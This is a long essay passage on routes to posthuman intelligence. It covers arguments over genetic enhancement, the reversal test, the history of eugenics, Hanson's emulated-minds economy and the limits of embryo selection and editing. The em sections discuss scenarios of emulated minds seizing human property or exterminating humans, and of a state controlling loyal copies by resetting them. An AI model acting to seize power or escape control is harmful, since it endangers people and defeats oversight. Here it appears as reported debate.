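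If Hoel's first premise is right and we cannot judge inhuman societies at all, he has no basis for calling them horrors. His argument therefore depends on his second premise, but enhanced humans might do well on his test, which is whether Shakespeare would still matter to them. They would still have parents, rivals and lovers, and clever people seem no less likely than others to enjoy *King Lear*. Hoel himself accepts that people who had eliminated disease or death might still find Shakespeare relevant, so he has little objection to very long lives.

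What he fears is the choices parents would make. In evolutionary theory, a gene for altruism can spread when

rb + Be > c

Here b is the benefit to the individuals helped, r is how closely they are related to the helper, and c is the cost to the helper. Hoel uses Be for any further benefit to the group. Parents who design a child can avoid the cost c by choosing intelligence over empathy, or athleticism over bravery, but the group then loses the benefit. Hoel expects the result to be brilliant, beautiful people who despise everyone else. Beren also warns that enhanced people may not care about others. Hoel's formula shows how a selfish choice could harm the group, but it doesn't show that parents would make that choice. Parents want more for their children than winning, and most work hard to teach them kindness.

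In *Apprehensions over Designer Babies*, a 2015 guest post, the economist Daniel Klein wants to preserve continuity with the past. He imagines people a century from now watching old videos of Mike Tyson and wondering how anyone found him menacing. Klein argues that people learn what greatness is by revering those who have it, in wisdom and virtue as well as in sport, and that reverence needs fairly stable standards. If each designed generation far surpassed the last, people could no longer make sense of anyone from Achilles to Rafael Nadal, and they would regard outstanding contemporaries as specialised breeds. Klein concludes that moral life would become shallower, because people approve of conduct only when they can sympathise with the person acting.

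Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, replied point by point. Caplan argues that economic growth since 1900 has also cut people off from the past, which he welcomes because he thinks the past was awful. He adds that most people have almost no sense of historical continuity to lose. He sees no reason for parents to select against sympathy, and thinks anyone who wants to stop progress needs to point to something like Hiroshima.

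Caplan is right that a loss of continuity matters little compared with ending poverty or disease. His comparison is a less convincing answer to Klein's main fear. Growth transformed how people live but left them with much the same emotions and abilities, which is why a modern reader can still understand Achilles' grief. We do not know whether people with altered brains would still understand it, though higher intelligence alone would not obviously stop them.

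### The reversal test

Advocates often suspect that such critics just prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to test this suspicion, which Benson-Tilsen later applied to the risk of extinction. They first cite evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one survey, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable power, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

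To apply the test to intelligence, imagine a safe, affordable treatment that would raise a population's average by 15 points on today's IQ scale.

1. A critic says that the rise would do more harm than good, perhaps because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons.
2. We ask the critic whether a safe treatment that lowered the average by 15 points would do more good than harm. Nearly everyone says no.
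3. The critic now believes that the present average is better than the alternatives on either side. If V(x) is how good the consequences are when the average is x, then V(100) is greater than both V(85) and V(115).
4. Such a peak, called a local optimum, is rare among all the values an average could take, so we ask the critic for a reason to think that we are at one.
5. If the critic has none, we have grounds to suspect status quo bias.

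Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons a critic might give for opposing greater human intelligence. The first is that evolution has already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favoured reproduction over well-being, and scarce food and the danger of giving birth to large-headed babies limited intelligence more than they would now. The second is the work of adapting, such as rewriting school curricula, but a society does that work once and keeps the benefit. The third is risk, though greater intelligence might also help people to prevent disasters. The fourth is that we owe nothing to people who do not yet exist, but people already alive could benefit from cures that a cleverer generation discovered.

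"The Reversal Test" then offers a double reversal. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly make up for it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep intelligence where it was. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing a healthy population, so someone who would leave it alone has a strong reason to approve of enhancement too. That judgment is about the whole outcome, so it already takes account of the risks and drawbacks of change.

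The test works well against vague predictions that smarter people would be bored or unhappy. It does not prove that enhancement is good, since a critic may have a sound reason to think the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord accept, for example, that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the trouble of altering clothes and buildings.

The test is also weaker for very large changes, which matter most here. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that it is less conclusive for them, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Bostrom's own cognitive threshold is more than eight standard deviations above the present average. A critic can support the first 15 points and still think that the best level lies far below that threshold. Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating the poison story many times and asking where anyone would stop. This is some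 challenge to the critic, but a person can be sure that the total change is too large without knowing which increase was the mistake.

The test does not answer some critics, because they object to something other than higher intelligence. Sandel thinks parents already have too much control over their children and would welcome less, so Bostrom and Ord concede that he may pass. The test covers only consequences, so it cannot settle Habermas's claim that designing a child is unjust. It also doesn't fit Hoel's main concern, which is that people stay close to what they are now, because a change in either direction would move them away from that. The present is also an optimum for equality, since raising or lowering the intelligence of one average person would make society less equal.

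### Eugenics by states and by parents

Governments have tried to improve human heredity before. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than 30 American states eventually sterilised over 60,000 people, many of them poor women in public institutions. In 1927 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled feeble-minded although her school record was ordinary. She later said that her foster parents had sent her away after their nephew raped her.

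Nazi Germany went much further. Under a 1933 law, special courts ordered the sterilisation of about 400,000 people, and from 1939 doctors and officials killed at least 200,000 disabled patients. Democracies continued their own programmes for decades after the war. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many under pressure, and Japan sterilised about 25,000 under a law that remained in force until 1996.

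Defenders of enhancement say that the great wrong of the old eugenics was coercion. Before he wrote against radical enhancement, Agar defended a "liberal eugenics" in which the state is neutral about what children should be like and parents may choose only traits that leave a child's options open. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a "genetic supermarket" with no central plan. Buchanan and three other bioethicists also object that the old programmes were unfair because they put their burdens on the weak and the poor, and say a new one could share both benefits and burdens. In 1969 the biologist Robert Sinsheimer had similarly contrasted the old eugenics, which bred from the fit and culled the rest, with a new one that could raise everyone to the highest genetic level.

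Sandel doubts that eugenics is objectionable only when it is coercive, and he compares two sperm banks. Robert Graham opened one in 1980 to collect sperm from Nobel laureates and improve the human stock, much as Muller had planned. California Cryobank has no such mission, but it recruits near Harvard, MIT and Stanford, accepts fewer than 5% of applicants, and looks for tall, dimpled graduates because customers want them. Sandel argues that anyone troubled by Graham's eugenics should be equally troubled by California Cryobank, since both treat children as products of design.

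The comparison shows that free choices can be eugenic, but not that they are as bad as forced sterilisation. Virginia took away Carrie Buck's ability to have another child, while a Cryobank customer gets a child she wants. Defenders are right to insist on that difference. The harder problem is whether parents would still be free to choose once enhancement became common. Sex selection, largely decided by families, has already distorted the balance of boys and girls in India and China. Fukuyama asks whether anyone could hold back if some people moved ahead, and the biologist Lee Silver has imagined private purchases alone dividing humanity into genetic castes.

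Governments might not stay neutral either. Klein expects them to take an interest in designing babies, as they did in schooling, and fears a ruling party could try to breed its own supporters. Caplan worries more that they will ban the technology. He thinks Western societies regard control over reproduction as totalitarian, and suggests that people today recoil from the 1927 ruling. One reader replied to his post that many people would still support compulsory sterilisation of parents with intellectual disabilities.

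Some liberal arguments for enhancement could also be used to justify state involvement. The liberal philosopher John Rawls wrote that a just society should at least preserve its general level of natural abilities and prevent serious genetic defects from spreading. Buchanan and his colleagues think that fair genetic improvement may be morally required. If justice requires it, a government has a reason to promote it. The government could pressure parents without sterilising anyone, for instance by refusing to pay for the care of a child whose disability they could have avoided.

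## The case that emulated minds will dominate instead

Enhanced humans could be far smarter than anyone now alive and still lose their leading place to minds that are quicker and cheaper to make. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out this possibility in the most detail. It describes a world, perhaps within a century, in which emulated minds, or "ems", do nearly all the work. These ems are only about as able as the best human workers, but they take over because anyone with spare hardware can copy them.

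### How ems would take over the economy

Emulating a mind requires detailed brain scans, models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers cheap enough to run the result. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson compares the work to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer can do this without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in.

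Who benefits would depend on which technology arrived last. If cheap computers came last, falling prices would give everyone warning, and many groups could start making ems at about the same time. If the cell models came last, one laboratory might succeed unexpectedly, and a few people would gain most of the advantage.

Once one emulated mind exists, more follow quickly. Hanson guessed in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. Each copy could start work immediately.

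Copying would then push wages down. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an em. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even if it had to borrow to pay for its hardware. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, and she keeps making copies until the wage reaches the lowest she would accept. Even if most lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones could supply the whole market. Hanson expects that once employers can choose among about a thousand scanned people, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Governments could prevent this by restricting copying, but he thinks they would need global coordination and strong surveillance to enforce the rules.

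Cheap labour would speed up growth. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so labour matters more than any other input. At present a country can build factories much faster than it can raise and educate the people to work in them, whereas an em economy would make its workers in factories too.

Hanson estimates the speed in two ways. The first, which Caplan quotes in a critical review of the book, starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. The second estimate comes from history. The hunting economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60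 times faster again. Another jump of a similar size would give a doubling time between

15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

and

15 years ÷ 60 ≈ 3 months

The 2008 article gives a week to a month, which is faster than its own figures imply. Hanson settled on one month for the book, which fits both estimates. Neither estimate is strong evidence, because a printer needs raw materials, power and space, and the historical estimate comes from only two transitions. Hanson calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" in the book's *Introduction* and admits that they extend a pattern nobody understands well.

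Bostrom argues that copying emulated minds could produce explosive growth even if no mind ever improves, because the number of skilled workers can grow as fast as people build computers. I. J. Good's feedback loop, by contrast, requires each generation of minds to design a more intelligent one. The biological path has no equivalent to copying, since nobody can copy an enhanced scientist.

### Life in an em city

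Employers would want the most productive workers, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand humans. All the copies of one person would form a clan, which would take legal responsibility for its members and advise them from the experience of millions of near-identical copies. Clan members would be as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state, and would spend at least half their waking hours working. Copies called "spurs" would do much of the work, each doing a task of a few hours and then ending or retiring to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks an em would see ending a spur as choosing not to remember an afternoon rather than as death.

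Ems could run at speeds from a millionth to a million times that of a human, and the cost would rise in proportion. The typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so it can complete a century-long career in five weeks. Bosses run faster than their staff, and speed becomes a mark of status. At a thousand times human speed, two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres, because signals take too long to travel further. Ems therefore crowd into a few tall, hot cities, where pipes carrying iced water take up about half the space. They mostly live in beautiful virtual surroundings, free of hunger, dirt and illness.

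One reader of Caplan's review asked what the ems would be producing, and for whom. Hanson replied in the comments that the em economy would be a subsistence economy, so most of its output would be what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. The economy could therefore double many times without making the average em any richer.

Biological humans live away from the cities. They can no longer earn wages, but they owned everything at the start, and their investments grow about as fast as the economy does. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the total value of what they own rises steeply. Only people who own assets can retire this comfortably. Hanson advises readers to acquire assets that do not depend on their wages, but much of the world's population has few of these and would need help from governments or relatives. In his 1994 essay, he suggests that humans could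 tax uploads.

The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, though it would seem like millennia to a typical em. Hanson does not claim to know what would come next.

### Why the minds stay ordinary

Hanson assumes that brains will remain too complicated for anyone to redesign, apart from a limited number of small adjustments. An em therefore keeps human motives and habits, and what researchers know about human workers, cities and firms should apply to ems too. Standard economics would be of little use for analyzing much stranger minds. Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He offers the result as a baseline from which others can work out variations. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch reports that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

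The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the assumption in a 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson had predicted that engineers would quickly make ems several orders of magnitude cheaper to run. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could do this without driving the ems insane could also improve their minds. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably copy far more detail than necessary, so engineers could cut costs greatly just by leaving some out. That is a good answer for the first ems but a much weaker one for the end of the era, because em brain scientists working at a thousand times human speed would by then have had a thousand years or more to study minds that they could pause, copy and alter.

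Hanson expects biological people to change even less. He argued in a 1994 essay that our poor understanding of the brain makes AI difficult and also prevents us from greatly modifying humans. This is a weak argument against embryo selection, which relies on correlations and so requires no more understanding of the brain than scanning does.

Speed is a much better argument. "We take decades to build," Hanson told Gizmodo, and each of us has to be trained separately. The 2008 article allows that an innovation that dramatically improved human labour would matter a great deal, as would one that replaced it. But an embryo selected on the first day of the em era would be at most a toddler when the era ended, so enhancement could hardly affect what happened during it. The variations that Hanson lists at the end of his book include faster AI progress and stronger global government, but not enhanced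 humans.

Without ems, people would benefit from reproducing slowly. The 1994 essay predicts that once the economy grows faster than humans can have babies, wealth per person must keep rising, at least until someone invents artificial wombs or resources run short. Ems would remove this benefit for anyone, enhanced or not, who lived on wages.

The argument from speed applies only once ems exist, and it does not show that they will arrive before a generation of enhanced children grows up. If enhanced adults came first, they might ban ems, or they might work out the cell models needed to make them. Employers would want to scan the most productive people available, so the largest em clans might descend from enhanced humans.

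### Caplan's objections

Caplan, who is also Hanson's colleague, spent much of 2016 arguing with him about the book. Caplan complains that only about 2% of it concerns biological humans, and says a writer with no opinion on whether ems are people would have given humans about half. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan (2016) calls this bizarre, since by Hanson's own account they become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asks how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to politics and religion. Caplan is right, because a year is long enough for everyone to lose their job, even though it is too short for a new generation to grow up.

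This complaint reflects a disagreement about whether ems count as people. Hanson tells readers he is describing the lives of their descendants, but Caplan thinks almost everyone would take "descendants" to mean biological humans. Hanson says he uses words such as "people" only to keep the book readable, not to make a philosophical claim. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and writes that they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder (Caplan 2016). If he is right, an age of ems would be wonderful for humans and hurt nobody, but it might contain more suffering than all of history if he is wrong. Ems' consciousness would not affect whether they take people's jobs, because employers only need the work.

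Their longest argument was about docility. Caplan reasons as follows:

1. Most humans would not regard ems as human, and neither would the law.
2. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies lived in, so owners could choose slavery.
3. Owners usually have to reward slaves as well as threaten them, because they do not know how much each one can do. If they set quotas too high, they end up punishing people who are already doing their best.
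4. An owner could test a few dozen copies to find out exactly what an em can do, and then threaten all the others with pain if they did less.
5. Owners would keep selecting the most obedient ems, so there would be little danger of revolt.

Hanson replies that the most productive people don't work this way. Threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour, and he knows of no research showing that frightened or "robot-like" workers do best in modern jobs. Caplan answers that the research covers workers who are free to quit, and points to the Soviet scientists who quickly built Stalin a nuclear bomb while fearing for their lives. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless people were killed in order to scan them, early volunteers would have to trust that their copies would be treated decently. He also thinks slavery would bring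 owners little profit, since free ems would already work for barely more than their running costs.

Caplan's example shows that fear can motivate brilliant people for a few years on a project with a clear goal. It is weak evidence about managers who must decide for themselves what is worth doing. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's blog, pointed out that a human owner who checked on typical ems once a day would leave them alone for about three years of the ems' time. That is far less supervision than a gang working in a field gets. Owners could appoint em overseers, but the overseers would have to be loyal. Hanson also read about the history of slavery to test Caplan's claim, though Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some statements in Hanson's summary are wrong.

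Hanson asked Caplan to check some random pages to measure how much of the book depends on docility. Caplan had said that at least 90% of the details would be wrong if ems were docile slaves, and after checking he lowered this to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson's own count from the same answers is 63%, or 31% without the objections that assume robot-like ems. The counts are not very informative, but they show that Hanson's account of em society is much more sensitive to this assumption than his economics is.

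Docility also affects whether humans would survive. Hanson hopes ems would leave human property alone because both groups would depend on the same laws and banks, as workers today leave pensioners' savings alone. Caplan replies that even a tiny risk adds up when ems live so fast. Suppose each em generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own, and about 100 generations pass in one human year. The chance that it happens within the year is

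1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The calculation assumes that each generation carries the same independent risk. The risk might instead fall over time if institutions grow stronger with age, or rise if ems gradually forget that they were ever human. Hanson says he never promised safety. After a public debate that October, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson had put the chance of extermination within a year at 30%, and Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Caplan is less worried because he expects docile ems. In that case, people would still be in charge on the digital path, and enhanced humans might own and govern an economy in which ems did the work.

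A state might also use loyal ems to take power. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman imagined a government that scans only experts who share its aims, tests copies for loyalty, and regularly resets them to an earlier state before their values can drift. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions, but twins can't be reset as ems can. If Shulman's method worked, one government could set the level of wages and copying, and Hanson's competitive market would never develop.

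Caplan is most dismissive of the growth forecast. He thinks zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources would get in the way, and he calls one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that ems would make the economy double every month. Hanson points out that similar obstacles did not stop farming or industry from speeding up growth. Past transitions show that such jumps are possible, but not that mines and power stations could expand thousands of times over in a year. On that point Caplan's doubts are reasonable, even if his odds are too extreme.

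### The forecast in 2026

Hanson expected ems to arrive before any other AI that could do most human jobs. In a talk, also called *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in their field how far it had come towards human abilities in that time. They usually said 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, human-level AI would take two to four centuries. His book therefore assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when the first ems appear.

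Developers have instead built today's most capable AI by training it on huge quantities of text and other data. It already writes software and proves difficult theorems. They didn't have to scan a brain or design intelligence by hand, which was the slow method Hanson had in mind. Like emulation, training can produce a capable mind without anyone understanding how it works.

Brain emulation has advanced much less. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Neuroscientists have used it to build simple computer models that predict how some of the fly's neurons respond to taste and touch. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The team had also recorded the activity of tens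 of thousands of the neurons in that sample while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the sample's volume.

An em also needs more than a wiring diagram. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not precisely how strongly each one affects the next, or how the connections change as the animal learns. Hanson wrote in 2008 that good models of every type of cell might take longer to develop than either the scans or the computers, and this still looks right. Powerful AI may speed up the work, but an em produced that way would enter an economy that already had cheap digital workers.

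Much of Hanson's economics does not depend on ems. His article for IEEE Spectrum says that rapid growth requires only machines that can do most important mental tasks as well as people. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machine intelligence in general. At first, machines do only the few jobs that suit them best, which makes human workers more productive and raises their wages. Later, machines take over most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers. This argument also applies to trained AI models, since a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its hardware allows. The world economy is nowhere near doubling every month, but AI still cannot do most physical work, so nobody has yet tested the forecast under the conditions Hanson described.

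Hanson's account of em society applies much less well to trained AI. A trained model did not grow up in a family, has no former life to remember, and may not want leisure, romance or a comfortable retirement. Hanson based his predictions about clans and work habits on the assumption that ems have human minds, and most of those predictions have no support without it. His hope that ems would respect human property is also weaker for trained AI, because it relied partly on ems' personal ties to the humans they came from. Caplan's prediction of docility may fit trained AI better than it fits ems, since developers can train a model to be obedient, though not yet reliably, instead of searching for an obedient person to scan.

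## How much smarter people could become

Because nobody can copy an enhanced scientist, the biological path depends on each one being far more capable than people are today. Embryo selection, the only genetic method clinics already offer, can raise a child's expected IQ by a few points. Larger gains would require methods that nobody has yet used to create a person, and polygenic scores that stay accurate for genomes unlike any that exist today.

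### Choosing the best of several embryos

A short formula gives the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one:

gain in IQ points = 15 × √(p/2) × i(n)

Here n is the number of embryos, and p is the share of the variance in IQ (the square of the SD) that the score predicts.

1. IQ has an SD of 15, so the part of it that the score predicts has an SD of 15 × √p across the population.
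2. A couple's embryos differ less than strangers do, because they all get their genes from the same two people. About half of the predicted variance remains among them, which lowers the SD to 15 × √(p/2).
3. The clinic chooses the highest of n embryos. If someone repeatedly draws n numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the highest number will average i(n). This is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

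With ten embryos and a score that predicts 20% of the variance, the expected gain is

15 × √0.10 × 1.54 ≈ 7.3 points

and with a score that predicts 33% it is

15 × √0.165 × 1.54 ≈ 9.4 points.

The best-known estimate is higher, at 11.5 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. It comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), for which Carl Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples. They assumed that common genetic variants account for half the variance in IQ, a figure from one early study. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) pooled 13 estimates and lowered the share to about a third. The last column of this table uses Shulman and Bostrom's assumption.

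| Embryos | p = 0.20 | p = 0.33 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

The gains grow slowly with the number of embryos because very high scores are rare. A score also has to explain four times as much of the variance in IQ to double the gain. Even if a score captured every genetic influence on IQ, which Branwen puts at about 80% of the variance, the best of ten embryos would gain less than 15 points.

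Patients rarely have ten embryos to choose from. A typical IVF cycle yields about five, and the best one may be lost to freezing, failed implantation, or miscarriage. Branwen simulated these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. Selecting embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 gained only 0.4 to 0.7 IQ points, compared with about 3 points for an ideal choice among ten. In a similar simulation of American clinics, a score that perfectly captured the effects of common variants gained about 1.6 points on average, and at least half of the simulated cycles gained nothing.

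In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) could end the shortage of eggs by supplying thousands of them. If p is 0.33, the best of 1,000 embryos would gain about 20 points, and the best of 10,000 about 24. One round of selection among a single couple's embryos is therefore unlikely to gain even 2 SD (30 points), however many embryos they have.

Bostrom's posthuman threshold is 8.3 SD, or about 125 IQ points, above the present average. Reaching it would take about 11 rounds of selection at 11.5 points a round, or about 17 at 7.3. If each round were an ordinary human generation, this would take three to five centuries. Both parents would have to come from selected lines every time, because a selected person who has children with an unselected one passes on only half of the advantage. The calculation also assumes that later rounds add as many points as the first.

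Some geneticists expect much less from selection. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one SD, which corresponds to a p of about 0.12 in the formula. The disagreement is mostly about how much a score can predict within one family.

### Tests on siblings

A polygenic score can predict IQ partly because it reflects upbringing. Parents who carry variants linked to education tend to pass them on and also to raise their children in homes with many books, so in studies of unrelated people the estimated effect of the variants includes some of the effect of the books. The part of the prediction that comes from upbringing doesn't help a couple choose between embryos, because all of them would grow up in the same home. Researchers can remove most of this problem by comparing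 siblings, who share a home but differ by chance in the genes they inherit.

In 2026 the developers of a commercial score published a test of this kind. They used 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults. None of the siblings were in the data used to build the score, and all had taken a 13-question reasoning test that lasts a few minutes. The score's correlation with the test results was 0.406 across families and 0.355 when people were compared only with their own siblings, so about an eighth of the association came from differences between families. Among 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, who took a longer set of tests, the correlation fell from 0.380 to 0.363.

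A test that lasts a few minutes is a noisy measure of ability. When people retake it, their two results have a correlation of only 0.61. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula, which divides the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability:

0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456

After a similar correction for the children, the two samples together give about 0.45, which squared is 0.20, the lower value of p used above. Without the correction, p would be about 0.13 in the British sample, and the best of ten embryos would gain just under 6 points. The correction is reasonable because selection would change a child's ability, not the child's luck on the day of a test, but it assumes that the errors are unrelated to genes.

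The developers have a product to sell and kept their algorithm secret, so nobody else can check its accuracy. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The developers did repeat their analyses with a score built from public data, and they report that their conclusions held. That supports their claim that the score keeps most of its predictive power when comparing members of the same family, but it doesn't confirm the exact accuracy of the commercial score.

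Other researchers are less optimistic. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop within families in different data. The sceptical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that, within families, a score could predict at most 14% of the variance in IQ, which would mean a gain of about 6 points from choosing among ten embryos. Most of the disagreement is therefore between 6 and 9 points, and all these figures assume ten healthy embryos.

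Scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from people of European descent. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited together with a nearby variant that does. These combinations differ between populations, so a variant that is a useful marker in one may not be in another. In the American sample, the commercial score kept 89% of its strength in Hispanic children, 66% in African American children and 59% in East Asian children, though the sample included only 136 East Asian children. At 66%, a couple choosing from ten embryos could expect to gain 4.8 points instead of 7.3.

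The environment may change as well. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics*, which compares a 1997 film about genetic selection with current science, relays a warning that researchers estimate polygenic scores from today's adults, but an embryo will grow up later, when the same variants may matter more or less. Nobody can test this directly yet because children born after polygenic selection are still very young.

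Evidence on disease scores has similar gaps. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* describes scores for 17 diseases, the best of which predicts up to 21% of the variation in underlying risk, but notes that researchers have tested very few disease scores within families. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* applied breast cancer scores to real embryos. The embryo with the best score and the one clinicians would have picked for its appearance typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. According to *PEStimate*, professional societies have criticised such screening, partly because the scores predict little and couples have few embryos.

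### Repeating selection in the laboratory

Iterated embryo selection avoids the wait between generations. In each cycle, technicians turn stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos into eggs and sperm, then combine these to make the next set of embryos. An encyclopedia entry on *iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing its current form in 2009. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom, who allow six months or less for the eggs and sperm to mature.

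At six months each, 11 to 17 rounds would take five to nine years instead of several centuries. In their abstract, Shulman and Bostrom predict significant but probably not drastic effects from embryo selection alone over 50 years, and say that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow "very large changes". The abstract is reproduced in *New Paper*, from MIRI, the AI research institute where Shulman worked.

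The gains would shrink if the programme started with one couple. Selection can only combine variants that the founders carry, and each round reduces the genetic differences between embryos. By the second round, technicians would be breeding siblings with each other. Everyone carries some variants that are harmful only when inherited from both parents, and inbreeding makes that more likely. Shulman and Bostrom suggest starting with many donors, or using part of each round to remove harmful variants instead of raising intelligence.

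Starting with many donors would leave parents with a child only distantly related to them. Cells from the final embryo could be bred with cells from the parents to restore the relationship, but Branwen points out that this would undo most of the work. The first programmes might also be so expensive that many families would have to share one set of selected embryos. Their children would then be more closely related to one another than to the people raising them.

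The score would become less accurate with each generation. When cells make eggs or sperm, they cut and rejoin their chromosomes, which slowly separates the markers in the score from the variants that affect intelligence. Researchers can re-estimate the score in each new generation of an ordinary population, but a laboratory programme would go through a dozen generations without anyone growing up and taking a test. Repeated selection also favours variants whose effects the original study overestimated, so the final embryo's score would probably be too high even if every gene acted independently.

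### Editing many sites

Gene editing could give a child variants that neither parent has, without breeding. Technicians would start with a list of variants they believe raise intelligence. For each one, they would design a guide, a short piece of RNA that matches the DNA at that site. They would put the guides into a cell with an editing enzyme such as CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts or alters the DNA at each match, and the cell's repair machinery would complete the change. They would then grow a colony from the cell and read its genome. If the edits had gone wrong, they would discard the colony; otherwise, they would edit the next batch of sites.

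Visscher and colleagues calculated how such edits might change the risk of disease. For each disease, they took up to ten of the variants most strongly linked to it, assumed that these variants cause it, and predicted the lifetime risk for a person with the safer version of each. The predicted risk fell from 10% to 0.2% for type 2 diabetes, from 6% to 0.1% for coronary artery disease, and from 5% to under 0.6% for Alzheimer's disease, but only from 15% to 9% for depression. The largest effect was on LDL cholesterol, which five edits would lower by about five standard deviations.

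If a few edits did as much for intelligence, the posthuman threshold would be close. Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, though, and its genetics look less promising. The huge effect on cholesterol comes from rare protective variants that most people lack. Nobody has found a common variant that adds several IQ points, and Branwen estimates that a typical one adds about 0.2. A study may also pick out a harmless marker instead of the variant that matters. This makes little difference to selection, which moves long stretches of DNA together, but editing the marker alone would do nothing. In Branwen's pessimistic case, technicians can make five safe edits and only one in ten hits a variant that matters, so the expected gain is

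5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 points.

If each useful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 125 points would take 625 useful edits, or 6,250 edits in total if nine in ten were useless. In 2019, researchers raised the record for edits in one cell from about 60 to about 2,600, but it is unclear whether their method could make different, useful changes at hundreds of separate sites.

More edits also mean more mistakes. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2020 study in which nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Newer methods make far fewer mistakes. Prime editing, which changes DNA without cutting both strands, recently produced fewer than one unwanted insertion or deletion per 500 edits in ordinary body cells. At one in 500, a programme of 625 edits would still leave about one such error in each cell.

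Editing an embryo directly may also change some of its cells and not others, producing a mosaic. Technicians can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they cannot know whether the rest are correct. Editing stem cells would be safer in this respect, because technicians can grow a colony from one cell and read its genome before making an embryo. But they would then have to produce a healthy baby from a cell that has spent months in a dish.

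### Making a healthy baby from an engineered cell

A liver cell and a nerve cell contain almost the same DNA. They behave differently because chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging help determine which genes each cell uses. The pattern of these marks is the cell's epigenetic state. As eggs and sperm develop, the body erases most of the old marks and adds new ones, including some that silence the mother's copy of certain genes and the father's copy of others. An embryo with the wrong marks may die early or develop abnormally, even if its DNA is perfect.

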